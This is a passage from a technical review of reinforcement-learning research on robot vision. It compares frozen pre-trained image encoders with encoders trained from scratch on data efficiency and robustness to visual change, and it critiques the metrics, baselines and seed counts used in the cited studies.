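| Score after 1,000,000 steps | 60% | 90% | B |
| Steps to 50% success | 167,000 | 333,000 | A |
| Steps to 80% success | never | 533,000 | B |
| Steps to 90% of own maximum | 180,000 | 540,000 | A |
| Average score over 400,000 steps | 45% | 30% | A |
| Average score over 1,000,000 steps | 54% | 63% | B |

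An engineer who knows how much data the robot can collect needs the score at that budget, while one who knows how well the robot must perform needs the number of steps it takes to reach that level. The area under the learning curve can be computed without choosing a budget or a target score, but it depends on where the run ends. In this example, A has the larger area for any run shorter than 700,000 steps, although B has the higher score from 400,000 steps on.

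The relative threshold favours A at any budget long enough for both agents to level off. It would also favour a useless agent that climbed linearly to 10% success in 100,000 steps and stayed there, because that agent would reach 90% of its own maximum after 90,000 steps, sooner than either A or B.

### Frozen encoders in model-based reinforcement learning

Model-based agents are a demanding test of whether pre-training saves data, because they already learn more from each step by training on predicted experience. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tests frozen encoders in two such agents. DreamerV3 compresses each image into a short code, learns to predict future codes and rewards, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. TD-MPC2 also predicts future codes and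 rewards, but doesn't reconstruct its input. Before each action, it uses these predictions to search for a good sequence of actions.

The researchers tested DreamerV3 with 12 published encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, R3M and VC-1. A trainable linear layer connected the frozen features to the rest of the agent. They also pre-trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on pictures from each task. They used five tasks from DMControl, four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill2 and one task in which an agent collects objects in a simulated room. Agents trained for 3 million steps on DMControl and 5 million on the others. Most configurations had six training seeds, but the object-collecting task had four seeds and only three frozen encoders. The researchers tested TD-MPC2 only on DMControl, with four seeds and fewer encoders.

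In most cases, the agent trained from scratch learned at least as fast as the agents with frozen encoders, most clearly on DMControl. Schneider and colleagues judged this from the plotted curves and calculated none of the four measures. On ManiSkill2, average returns stayed at or below roughly 0.3 of the maximum, so those curves provide little evidence about which method would first reach a useful level of performance.

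Two details of the set-up make the result more convincing. The from-scratch encoder worked with images of 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels, while most of the frozen encoders received 224 by 224. The autoencoder also lagged, even though it had trained on images from the task itself, so a gap between real photographs and simulated scenes cannot explain its lag. Its curve also makes it look more sample-efficient than it was, because the task images used for pre-training don't count as steps.

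Other details favoured learning from scratch. The frozen transformers reduced each image to a single vector of 768 to 1,536 numbers, and HIVE-Bench found that this kind of reduction removes most of a policy's success. The from-scratch version of DreamerV3 also learned partly by reconstructing images, whereas the frozen versions reconstructed only the encoder's features and so could not recover any details the features lacked, such as the position of a small object.

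### Reward prediction as an explanation

Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' predictions. They trained agents on Pendulum Swingup, a DMControl task outside their main ten, and tested the predictions on 200 recorded trajectories. Agents that predicted reward badly tended to perform badly (r = −0.66, p = 0.004), while errors in predicting future codes had little relation to task performance (r = −0.22, p = 0.4). The researchers suggest that pre-training discards information about reward, because none of the encoders were pre-trained with reward. In the from-scratch agents, states with similar rewards had more similar codes.

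The correlation is weaker support for this than its p-value suggests. It is based on 17 combinations of algorithm and encoder, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to −0.87. The prediction errors come from one task and the performance scores from others, and those scores appear to be returns in visually changed scenes rather than measures of learning speed. One encoder, pre-trained to segment scenes, predicted reward well but still performed poorly. Poor performance could also cause the prediction errors, since an agent with a bad policy rarely visits high-reward states and so has few examples for learning to predict high rewards.

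Jones and colleagues partially tested whether fixed features slow learning because they lack information about reward. If they do, updating the encoder should speed learning up. They trained DreamerV3 with frozen, partially fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 and CLIP, for one million steps on a table-top task and 400,000 in a driving simulator. DINOv2 supplied the features of all its patches. Fine-tuning did not clearly speed up learning. In driving, the error in reward prediction levelled off within 50,000 steps for every encoder, and the error in image reconstruction within 25,000. The error in predicting future codes took about 150,000 steps to level off. Learning to represent images was evidently not the slowest part of the task, so pre-training could save little time.

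They suggest that the small convolutional network learns useful features quickly because its design is based on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. But its learning rate was also ten times that of the fine-tuned encoders, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### How a relative threshold hides a weak agent

Jones and colleagues used the relative threshold. The table gives the median of three training seeds in thousands of steps, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

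| Encoder | Driving | Table top |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 193 (64–217) | 729 (602–787) |
| DINOv2, frozen | 218 (196–283) | 559 (514–627) |
| DINOv2, partially fine-tuned | 298 (284–323) | 618 (450–631) |
| DINOv2, fully fine-tuned | 265 (260–275) | 601 (504–686) |
| CLIP, frozen | 238 (56–318) | 559 (420–675) |
| CLIP, partially fine-tuned | 312 (297–314) | 694 (647–780) |
| CLIP, fully fine-tuned | 236 (180–276) | 750 (693–782) |

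Most of the ranges overlap, and the researchers conclude that the encoders are indistinguishable in efficiency. But in driving, frozen CLIP had a much lower return than any other agent. It still looks more efficient than fully fine-tuned DINOv2, one of the two agents with the highest returns, because it reached its own threshold in a median of 238,000 steps, compared with 265,000 for DINOv2. One frozen CLIP run passed its threshold after 56,000 steps, so it improved very little in the remaining 344,000. If the threshold had been an absolute return near the other agents' final returns, frozen CLIP would probably never have reached it.

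The same problem affects the from-scratch agent. In driving, its range lies entirely below those of partially fine-tuned DINOv2, fully fine-tuned DINOv2 and partially fine-tuned CLIP, the three agents that Jones and colleagues single out for strong driving performance. These three may look slow only because they kept improving after the from-scratch agent had levelled off.

The relative threshold is less misleading on the table top, where most agents ended with similar returns. The two agents with frozen encoders had the lowest median number of steps to the threshold, 170,000 fewer than the from-scratch agent. They may really need fewer steps, but three seeds are too few to establish this, and their somewhat lower final returns also made their thresholds easier to reach.

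A permutation test found no significant difference between any two learning curves. Such a test pools the runs of two methods, reassigns them at random, and checks how often the curves end up at least as far apart as the real ones. If it reassigns whole runs, six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves the area between the curves unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 splits match the real difference, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. In that case, the test could not have found a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference was.

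### Changing the number of demonstrations

Pre-training should help most when there are few demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues trained policies on 10, 25 and 100 demonstrations per task in DMControl, with three training seeds. The frozen encoders did slightly better with 10 demonstrations, but the network trained from scratch on shifted images did better with 100. Testing only 10 or only 100 demonstrations would not have shown this reversal.

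Every method's performance fell quickly as the number of demonstrations decreased. Hansen and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is learning what to do rather than learning to see, since otherwise the frozen encoders should have performed much better with 10 demonstrations. This is plausible but not certain, because a frozen encoder helps only if its features suit the task. Training a policy on the simulator's exact object positions would test the inference more directly, because if that policy also failed with 10 demonstrations, vision could not be the cause.

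The ranking of pre-trained encoders also changes with the data budget. Liang and colleagues trained the shared policies of HIVE-Bench on subsets of their demonstrations. On RoboTwin, increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 raised frozen SigLIP2's score by 34.94 percentage points and put it 14 points ahead of frozen DINOv3. SigLIP2 must have started at about 9%, with DINOv3 somewhat higher, so a small pilot study would have favoured DINOv3.

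The benefit of extra data also depends on how many tasks share a policy. On four RoboCasa tasks, doubling the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 per task added 10 to 13 points for policies shared across tasks, while the change for single-task policies was between −0.17 and +3.83 points.

Each policy in these sweeps received the same number of updates, so training on 50 demonstrations per task repeated each demonstration ten times as often as training on 500. Memorising the demonstrations may explain part of the lower score with 50. Giving every policy the same number of passes over its data would avoid this, but policies with little data would then get very few updates. Each configuration also appears to have been trained with only one seed, which matters less for a gain of 35 points than for the smaller gains.

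### Few demonstrations with many environment steps

A method that uses few demonstrations may still use a lot of data. Hansen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *MODEM*, gave a model-based agent five demonstrations and 100,000 environment steps, which they equate to about an hour of real robot time on the Adroit tasks. Their method, MoDem, first trains the encoder and policy by behaviour cloning. It then runs this policy with added noise to collect experience for the predictive model. Finally, it trains all three through further interaction, sampling the demonstrations far more often than their share of the data.

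Hansen, Lin and colleagues found that MoDem reached an average success rate of 53% on the three Adroit tasks, while the methods they compared it with almost never succeeded. They also tested a version of MoDem with a frozen R3M encoder. Over five training seeds, the version that learned its encoder on the task was more sample-efficient. Randomly shifting the images was essential for that version but didn't help the frozen one. They suggest that R3M's features already change little when an image shifts.

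This result is compatible with the one for 10 demonstrations in DMControl, where frozen encoders were slightly ahead, if frozen features help mainly when task images are scarce. MoDem's encoder learns from the images of 100,000 steps of practice as well as the five demonstrations, and from predicting rewards and future codes. Behaviour cloning on the same five demonstrations failed even with R3M. However, the two results also differ in tasks and learning methods, and R3M may have been at a disadvantage because MoDem was designed around a trainable encoder. The researchers note that freezing still reduces the compute needed for training, so the choice trades robot time against processor time.

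### A baseline tuned for a different budget

An earlier dispute over model-based and model-free reinforcement learning shows how much a data-efficiency result can depend on the baseline's settings. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, a model-based agent that learns to predict the next frames of a video game and trains on those predictions. They tested it on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 interactions per game, about two hours of play, a benchmark now known as Atari 100k. They compared it mainly with Rainbow, a model-free agent that learns from stored experience. They used SimPLe's score as an absolute threshold and counted the interactions Rainbow needed to match it. Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions as SimPLe on more than half the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway.

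Rainbow's developers had designed it for 50 million interactions. Kaiser and colleagues did retune it, but for one million, ten times the budget of the test. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted it to the smaller budget with three changes:

- The agent made an update after every interaction instead of every fourth.
- It began learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000.
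- Each update took into account the rewards of the next 20 steps instead of 3.

This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% higher after 100,000. It learned from 3.2 million stored samples, compared with the 15.2 million that SimPLe generated with its model. It won on 17 of the 26 games against the scores in SimPLe's first preprint, but against SimPLe's later, improved scores, each method won 13.

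van Hasselt and colleagues had expected stored experience to do well. If a model starts from a situation the agent has already met and predicts what happens next, the best it can do is reproduce what really happened, which the agent has already stored. Any error in the model makes the practice worse. They argue that a model is more useful for planning ahead from the current situation, where the agent has no stored outcome to consult.

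Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, attributed SimPLe's advantage to the number of updates. Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four interactions. SimPLe adds 800,000 simulated steps to every 6,400 real ones, so an agent that updated at Rainbow's rate on all of them would make

$$r = \frac{800{,}000 + 6{,}400}{6{,}400} \times \frac{1}{4} = 31.5$$

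updates per real interaction, 126 times as many as Rainbow. Kielak raised Rainbow's rate to 8 and also won 13 of the 26 games. The table gives scores after 100,000 interactions on four of them.

| Game | SimPLe | Rainbow as tuned by Kaiser and colleagues | Rainbow as tuned by Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.7 | 0.1 | 25.0 |
| Hero | 2,656.6 | 2,676.3 | 6,458.8 |
| Pong | 12.8 | −19.5 | 1.3 |
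| CrazyClimber | 62,583.6 | 12,558.3 | 21,327.8 |

The retuned baseline beat SimPLe on Freeway, which had been SimPLe's best case. SimPLe still scored much higher on Pong and CrazyClimber, so its model may have helped on some games. Training SimPLe took over three weeks, while Kielak's Rainbow finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores.

Kielak goes too far in crediting the whole improvement to extra updates. The retuned Rainbow also explored for a shorter time and refreshed part of its network more often. The version by van Hasselt and colleagues did equally well against SimPLe with one update per interaction instead of eight, so the other settings must matter too. Still, the two papers show that a model-free agent tuned for this budget could match SimPLe.

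Small changes removed most of the gap, as with the from-scratch baseline in the PVR paper. The Atari comparison was unfair even with equal numbers of interactions, because SimPLe could do far more learning per interaction. Data augmentation later brought further gains, and *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports that modest changes to the training images gave better results than earlier model-based methods.

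### Progress in learning from scratch

From-scratch methods have kept improving, so a frozen encoder that beats an older method may not beat a current one. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the network that DrQ-v2 and many of its successors use. It added layers to control the size of the features, limited the growth of the weights, and changed how the agent estimates future reward. To offset the extra computation, it shrank the image early in the network, before the most compute-intensive layers.

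V-Simba was tested on 29 tasks from DMControl, Adroit and Meta-World, with five training seeds and the same settings throughout. After one million steps, it had a higher average score than DrQ-v2 on all three benchmarks. It also beat DrM, the from-scratch method that Williams and Polydoros compared with frozen encoders. It was the only method to succeed on the Adroit task of hammering a nail within this budget.

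Kim and colleagues also plotted one task, in which a simulated dog learns to stand, against both environment steps and compute. V-Simba was ahead of DrQ-v2 on both plots. It trained for a million DMControl steps in 4.8 hours, compared with 5.4 for DrQ-v2, and had 5.0 million parameters instead of 7.2 million. The compute plot matters because a method can save data by computing more per step, as SimPLe did. If each step takes $c$ seconds, reaching a threshold takes $c \, n_{\tau}$ seconds. In the timings by Hansen and colleagues, DrQ-v2 took 27% longer per frame with a frozen encoder, so the frozen version would have to reach the same score in about 22% fewer steps to finish at the same time.

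On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, every method's average return stayed at about 10 or less out of a possible 1,000, so those tasks can't show which method learns faster. Removing any one of seven components lowered V-Simba's average score over the 29 tasks, but by less than the reported margins of error.

Kim and colleagues did not test a frozen encoder, so their study doesn't show that learning from scratch now needs less data than pre-training. Several of their changes are to the policy head and the estimate of future reward, and an agent with a frozen encoder could use them too. A fair comparison would give both agents the same improvements before measuring how much data each needs.

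## Tests under visual change

Almost every score so far comes from scenes that look as they did in training, but a robot in use has to handle evening light, new tablecloths and unfamiliar objects. To test visual robustness, researchers train an agent in scenes with one appearance, change the colours, backgrounds, lighting or textures, and run it again without further training. These tests show some of the largest differences between frozen and from-scratch encoders, but studies disagree about which does better.

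### What changes and what stays the same

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define the test formally. The training and test environments share the same states, actions, rewards and rules of motion. They differ only in the observation function $\Omega$, which turns a state into an image. If $J_{\Omega}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that function, the visual generalisation gap is

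$$\Delta_{vis}(\pi) = |J_{\Omega_{train}}(\pi) - J_{\Omega_{eval}}(\pi)|$$

Return in the training scene gives only the first term. This term is the same for any two policies that choose the same actions for every image the training scene can produce, even if they act differently on other images. For example, one policy might find a red drawer handle by its shape and another by its colour. Both open the drawer every time while the handle is red, but the policy that relies on colour may fail if someone paints the handle blue. More test episodes in the original scene can't reveal this difference, because the handle is red in all of them.

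In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026), two of the navigation agents, one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and one with a frozen MAE encoder, reached their goal in 92% of episodes in the training house. After a complete redecoration, the DINOv2 agent succeeded in 66% of episodes and the MAE agent in 26%.

A frozen encoder's features still change when the images change. Zelezetsky and colleagues measured how the features of a small convolutional encoder shifted in a simple platform game when the background was altered, distracting figures were added or the agent's appearance was changed. The ten directions in which the features had varied most during training accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average features. The visual changes mostly moved the features further along these directions, to values that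 the policy head had rarely received as input. Frozen DINOv2 features shifted in a similar way under mild and moderate changes. An agent's robustness to visual change therefore depends on its policy head as well as its encoder.

### Augmentation that resembles the test

Hansen and colleagues trained their agents only in the original DMControl scenes, then tested them on altered versions of the tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. One version randomises the colours of the agent, floor and background, and the other plays an unrelated video in the background. The table gives normalised returns for behaviour cloning, averaged over four tasks and five training seeds.

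| Test | From scratch, colour jitter | From scratch, image overlay | Best of PVR, MVP and R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 53.1 ± 1.6 | 39.3 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 0.9 |
| Video background | 33.0 ± 3.2 | 46.6 ± 1.3 | 9.2 ± 5.8 |

Both from-scratch versions trained on randomly shifted images with a second augmentation. One used colour jitter, which randomly changes the images' colours, and the other used overlay, which blends the images with pictures from an unrelated dataset. Each version scored about 14 points higher than the other on the test that resembles its augmentation, which was random colours for jitter and video backgrounds for overlay.

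This was not apparent from scores in the original scenes, where the best frozen encoders averaged about 72% of the maximum return on the same four tasks and the from-scratch network with random shifts alone averaged 69%.

An engineer who knows that a robot will work under changing light can reasonably vary the light in training, whether this makes the robot robust or just shows it the test conditions in advance. The distinction does matter for a claim that learning from scratch copes better with visual change in general, because nobody can train for every change in advance. Zelezetsky and colleagues point out that augmentation methods assume that the training changes cover the test changes, and can fail when they don't.

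The mismatched pairs in the table are better evidence for the general claim. On video backgrounds, the network trained with jitter beat the best frozen encoder by 24 points, although altering an image's colours is very different from playing a video behind the agent. On random colours, the network trained with overlay led by only two points, and this pair is not fully mismatched because blending a picture into a scene also tints it. Some of the robustness therefore extends beyond the type of change used in training, but two pairs are too few to establish how far. Hansen and colleagues also note that their augmented images still differ visibly from the test scenes.

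The comparison also confounds the source of the encoder with the use of augmentation. PVR was pre-trained with colour jitter, but MVP and R3M were not. MVP and R3M were no more robust than a from-scratch network trained with random shifts alone, and Hansen and colleagues credit jitter with improving robustness both in PVR and in learning from scratch. Jitter had little effect when they applied it only while training a policy head on frozen features. This is likely because a frozen encoder can't learn to discard colour, so the small head has to compensate for colour's effect on the features.

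Choosing settings can also give a method information about the test. The behaviour-cloning scores again average the three best of many tests during training. If the researchers picked these from tests in the changed scenes, they chose the version of each policy that happened to do best in those scenes. A similar problem may affect the method of Zelezetsky and colleagues, which adds noise to the features, along their most variable directions, instead of altering the images. In their platform game it raised the peak average return by up to 20%. But they report the best noise strength and schedule for each kind of change. If they chose these by test score, the test results influenced how the agent was trained, even though it never trained on an altered image.

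### Unseen variations and unseen kinds of change

Two studies with the same model-based algorithm, DreamerV3, reached opposite conclusions about frozen encoders.

| | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance in training | Colours, sizes or objects vary | Table texture fixed, weather mostly sunny and clear |
| Change at test time | Held-out variations of the same kinds | A new table texture, or fog, rain and darkness |
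| Pre-trained encoders | Frozen | Frozen, partially fine-tuned, fully fine-tuned |
| Training seeds | Mostly 6 | 3 |
| Higher return after the change | From scratch | Frozen and partially fine-tuned |

Schneider and colleagues varied the scenes during training and held out 20% of the variations for testing. In DMControl, they changed background colours and scaled the dimensions of objects by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. In some of the robot-arm tasks, they held out combinations of objects and positions. The from-scratch agent had the highest average return on held-out scenes in all three groups of tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, even the best returns were about a tenth of the maximum, so those results are weak evidence about competent agents. Scaling a body can also change how it moves, so the DMControl test may not be purely visual.

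Jones and colleagues call it a "hard" shift when something that stayed constant in training changes at test time. They report how much of its original return each agent lost:

| Change | From scratch | Pre-trained agent with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partially fine-tuned) |
| Driving, weaker weather change | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Driving, stronger weather change | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

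The loss of 106% means that the from-scratch agent did worse than one acting at random. When the table changed from light to dark wood, the robot tended to turn its wrist camera away from the table. Fully fine-tuned agents did the same. In driving, they still earned substantial returns under the weaker weather change, but their returns collapsed under the stronger one.

Partial fine-tuning often gave the best compromise. Jones and colleagues compared frozen, partially fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of each encoder under the hardest visual change in each environment. The partially fine-tuned version had the highest return in three of the four comparisons, and the frozen version did best in the other, DINOv2 in driving. In unchanged scenes, however, full fine-tuning gave the highest table-top returns of any pre-trained agent, so measuring only those returns would favour updating every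 layer.

The table-top experiment also helps to explain the disagreement with Schneider and colleagues, because it includes an easier test modelled on theirs. In that test, the table stayed the same, but the robot had to pick up unfamiliar objects from new positions. Agents lost only 4.7% of their return on average, and those with pre-trained encoders did worse than the from-scratch agent. When the table texture changed too, the ranking reversed. Both tests used the same trained agents, so the kind of change must have caused the reversal.

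Varying the scene during training works much like augmentation. If the background takes many colours, a policy that relies on one colour loses reward, so training pushes a from-scratch encoder to discard colour. A policy can rely on the table's light wood grain without losing reward if the grain never changes during training. A frozen encoder has already been trained on images of many kinds of wood, so a new grain should change its features less. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that the from-scratch agent represented the old and new tables in clearly separate groups, while the representations overlapped in agents with frozen encoders.

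The from-scratch agent may still be weaker than it needed to be, because Jones and colleagues describe no augmentation for it and the DMControl results suggest that augmentation can help a lot. They also tested only one new table texture, which may have been unusually hard or easy.

### One visual factor at a time

The driving test combines changes such as fog, rain and darkness, so it is impossible to tell which one caused a failure. Srivastava and colleagues separated the factors in five simulated houses. In each house, an agent had to find a goal object (a bed, a fridge or a television). The researchers changed the surfaces of walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky, the goal object, the other objects or the amount of clutter. The floor plan, goal location and 25 starting positions stayed the same. A program checked that every changed house had the same reachable floor area as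 the original.

The study compared eight types of agent, each trained for 300,000 steps with five seeds in each of five houses, or 25 runs per type. PPO is model-free, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are model-based. I-JEPA is an encoder pre-trained to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. The table gives average success rates in percent, and the drop in percentage points, when all the factors changed at once.

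| Agent | Training house | Full change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 93 | 29 | 64 |
| PPO, from scratch with colour jitter | 93 | 34 | 59 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90 | 39 | 51 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92 | 26 | 66 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92 | 66 | 26 |
| DreamerV3, from scratch | 76 | 62 | 14 |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 99 | 54 | 45 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99 | 80 | 19 |

DINOv2 made both PPO and TD-MPC2 more robust, but freezing a pre-trained encoder was not enough by itself. PPO with frozen MAE ended slightly below PPO trained from scratch and far below TD-MPC2 trained from scratch. Encoder size can't explain why MAE did worse than the from-scratch network, which has only 4.8 million parameters including the policy head. DINOv2 is larger than MAE and was pre-trained on more images, which may contribute to the gap between them. MAE and I-JEPA share an architecture and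 differ only in how they were pre-trained.

Changing one factor at a time reveals different weaknesses. The success rates below exclude runs that never learned the training house. The goal-object column covers the four houses that had a suitable replacement object.

| Agent | Lighting | Sky | Goal object | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 93 | 75 | 58 | 59 |
| PPO, from scratch with colour jitter | 93 | 87 | 78 | 59 |
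| PPO, frozen MAE | 84 | 86 | 87 | 47 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 72 |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 96 | 93 | 98 | 75 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 89 |

New surfaces lowered performance the most on average, while clutter, which the table leaves out, had almost no effect. Replacing the bed with a different one lowered the performance of PPO trained from scratch about as much as repainting the whole house. The new bed shifted the distribution of pixel values by only about one level out of 255, while new lighting shifted it by five or six and did no harm. The size of this shift is therefore a poor measure of how hard a test is.

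Colour jitter raised PPO's success by 20 points with a new goal object and by 12 under the new sky, but did not raise it under new surfaces. The new sky mainly shifts the colour balance, so it is more like jitter than a new goal object is, since the object can also differ in shape. Jitter's similarity to the visual change therefore doesn't fully explain where it helped. The benefit shrank with further training. In houses where everything except clutter had changed, jitter raised success from 27% to 47% after 150,000 steps, but only from 29% to 35% after 300,000. Jitter also slowed learning in the training house, where the agent with jitter was still eight points behind after 150,000 steps.

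The effects of separate changes don't add up to the effect of the full change. For PPO, the separate losses sum to 94 points, but the full change reduced success by only 64. This can happen because success can't fall below zero and two changes can cause the same episode to fail. For TD-MPC2, the separate losses sum to 34 points, but the full change reduced success by 45, so it coped with some changes only when the rest of the house was unchanged. An agent that passes a test of each change alone may still fail when the changes occur together.

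The results also differ greatly between houses. Under the full change, PPO trained from scratch reached 79% in the smallest house, against 78% with frozen DINOv2. In another house, the scores were 22% and 82%. An experiment in either house alone, even with many training seeds, would have given a misleading estimate of the benefit of DINOv2. Each house had only one set of new surfaces, so the results can't separate the effect of a particular repaint from that of the house. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the agents may have memorised where the goal was and used wall and floor patterns to locate themselves. If so, some of the drop in scores with new surfaces may come from losing those landmarks.

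### Three explanations for the conflict

Srivastava and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested, for why DINOv2 helped their model-based agent but not those of Schneider and colleagues:

- Schneider and colleagues varied the appearance of their scenes during training.
- Their simulated scenes look different from furnished rooms.
- They connected the frozen features to the agent through a single linear layer.

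The reversal in the table-top experiment supports the first explanation, but that explanation can't account for every result. Hansen and colleagues also kept the appearance fixed in training and then introduced unseen kinds of change, yet frozen MVP and R3M were no more robust than the from-scratch network with random shifts. They used the plain, abstract scenes of DMControl, which fits the second explanation, because pre-training on photographs should help more in a furnished room than with a stick figure on a chequered floor. But they didn't test DINOv2, so the choice of encoder could also be responsible.

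The third explanation is the weakest. Schneider and colleagues report that replacing the linear layer with several nonlinear ones made a negligible difference. Jones and colleagues used the projection layer already present in DreamerV3 and still found large benefits. However, they passed it the features of every DINOv2 patch, whereas Schneider and colleagues passed one vector per image, so the input to the layer may matter more than the layer itself.

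A direct test of the first explanation would be to train the navigation agents in several redecorated versions of each house and test them in another. If the from-scratch agents then caught up with the pre-trained ones, the two results would no longer conflict.

### Absolute success and the size of the drop

TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 is the better choice for the redecorated house because it ended at 80% success in the full-change test, while DreamerV3 ended at 62%. DreamerV3 would rank as the most robust agent by drop alone, since it had the smallest drop in the table, at 14 points against 19 for TD-MPC2 with DINOv2.

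Success after the change indicates how well the agent will work in the changed environment. The drop in success indicates how much the agent's behaviour depends on what changed, but it also depends on the agent's success before the change. An agent with 10% success can't lose more than 10 points, and one that acts at random loses nothing. Under the formal definition by Zelezetsky and colleagues, a random agent generalises perfectly because its gap is zero.

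Dividing by the original success rate doesn't fully solve this. DreamerV3 kept 82% of its original success (62 out of 76) and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 kept 81%, so DreamerV3 still comes out slightly ahead. The remaining problem is that five of DreamerV3's 25 runs never learned the task, which Srivastava and colleagues define as less than 50% success in the training house. If a share $q$ of the runs failed to learn, the average drop is

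$$D = (1-q)\,D_{learned} + q\,D_{failed}$$

A run that never learned already has a low success rate, which can't fall much further, so $D_{failed}$ is near zero and lowers the average drop. $D_{failed}$ can also be negative. In the house with the television, DreamerV3's average success rose from 62% to 77% after the full change, probably because some failed runs happened to do better under the new conditions.

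Excluding DreamerV3's 5 failed runs out of 25 raises its success in the training house from 76% to 91%, but makes the agent look much less robust to changes in appearance. The effect is clearest in the houses where everything except clutter had changed. Over all runs, DreamerV3 kept 79% of its original success there and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 kept 83%. When Srivastava and colleagues excluded the failed runs and compared the agents house by house, the gap grew from 4 to 19 percentage points.

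Excluding failed runs is reasonable when measuring how much a competent agent depends on appearance. But it gives engineers a misleading estimate of what they will get, because one DreamerV3 run in five produced an agent that didn't work even in the original house. Reporting the share of failed runs, the success rate across all runs and the drop among successful runs would serve both purposes.

DINOv2's advantage does not depend on this choice, because both versions of PPO and TD-MPC2 learned the training house reliably. Scores were also similar across three evaluations of the full change, at 80%, 81% and 83% for TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 and 62%, 66% and 67% for DreamerV3. Some of DreamerV3's variation comes from six agents that the researchers retrained after losing the saved models.

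### Which encoders stay robust

Given the gap between DINOv2 and MAE, an engineer would want to know whether a robust encoder can be identified in advance. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pre-trained encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each encoder and trained 60 policies on it by behaviour cloning, using three seeds and two camera angles per task. They then changed the lighting and textures or placed up to nine distracting objects in the scene.

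Encoders designed for robots did well in the original scenes but not in the changed ones. Before the change, R3M and VIP, another encoder pre-trained on videos of people, easily beat the standard ImageNet encoders. Afterwards, a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, beat R3M, VIP and MVP. The best robot encoder ranked seventh overall, and the success rate of one version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

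Among transformers, the best predictor of success after a change was how well the encoder separated objects from their background, although nobody had trained it to do so. A transformer gives some image patches more weight than others when it summarises an image. Burns and colleagues compared the heavily weighted area $A$ with the true outline $B$ of the objects, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

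The index is 1 if the areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Computing it requires no policy training. It also stayed useful when distracting objects appeared, even though an encoder that picks out objects might pick out the wrong ones. For transformers, neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for recognising objects by shape rather than texture predicted robustness well. Shape preference looked more promising for convolutional networks.

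Jones and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the Jaccard index and return under their hardest changes (0.80 in driving and 0.81 on the table top). Unlike Burns and colleagues, they found that ImageNet accuracy correlated even more strongly with return (0.92 and 0.86). This is probably because they included fine-tuned encoders, whose ImageNet accuracy falls as training on the task overwrites what they learned before. Accuracy then measures how much an encoder has forgotten rather than how good it was to begin with. The correlations are based on only two encoders, with three versions of each. Neither measure reliably identifies the best version, because partial fine-tuning often improved robustness while lowering both.

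Augmentation during pre-training may also affect robustness. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, DINO and MoCo-v3 were among the more robust methods, and both alter their training images much more than MAE does. A transformer pre-trained with labels on pictures in altered artistic styles was also robust. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation matters more than whether the images have labels. This is plausible, but the encoders differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

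They checked their main finding on a physical robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under changed lighting and from new positions. A policy that started from MoCo-v3 succeeded in four of ten attempts, and one that started from MVP succeeded in none. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time. The study compares pre-trained encoders only with one another, so it can help in choosing which encoder to freeze but not in deciding whether to freeze one or learn from scratch.

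## Random seeds: statistical theory and repeated runs

Many of the results so far come from three or five training runs per method, and some from a single run. Repeating those experiments with new training seeds would change the scores and reverse some close rankings. The number of runs a comparison needs depends mainly on the size of the true difference relative to this variation.

### Training runs, test episodes and tasks

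A measured score varies because a new training seed produces a different policy, the same policy's results vary by chance between test episodes, and some tasks are harder than others. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of variation in a small simulated grid world where an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent, one with a memory and one without, 30 times each, tested every final policy on the same 64 maps, and then repeated the test three times.

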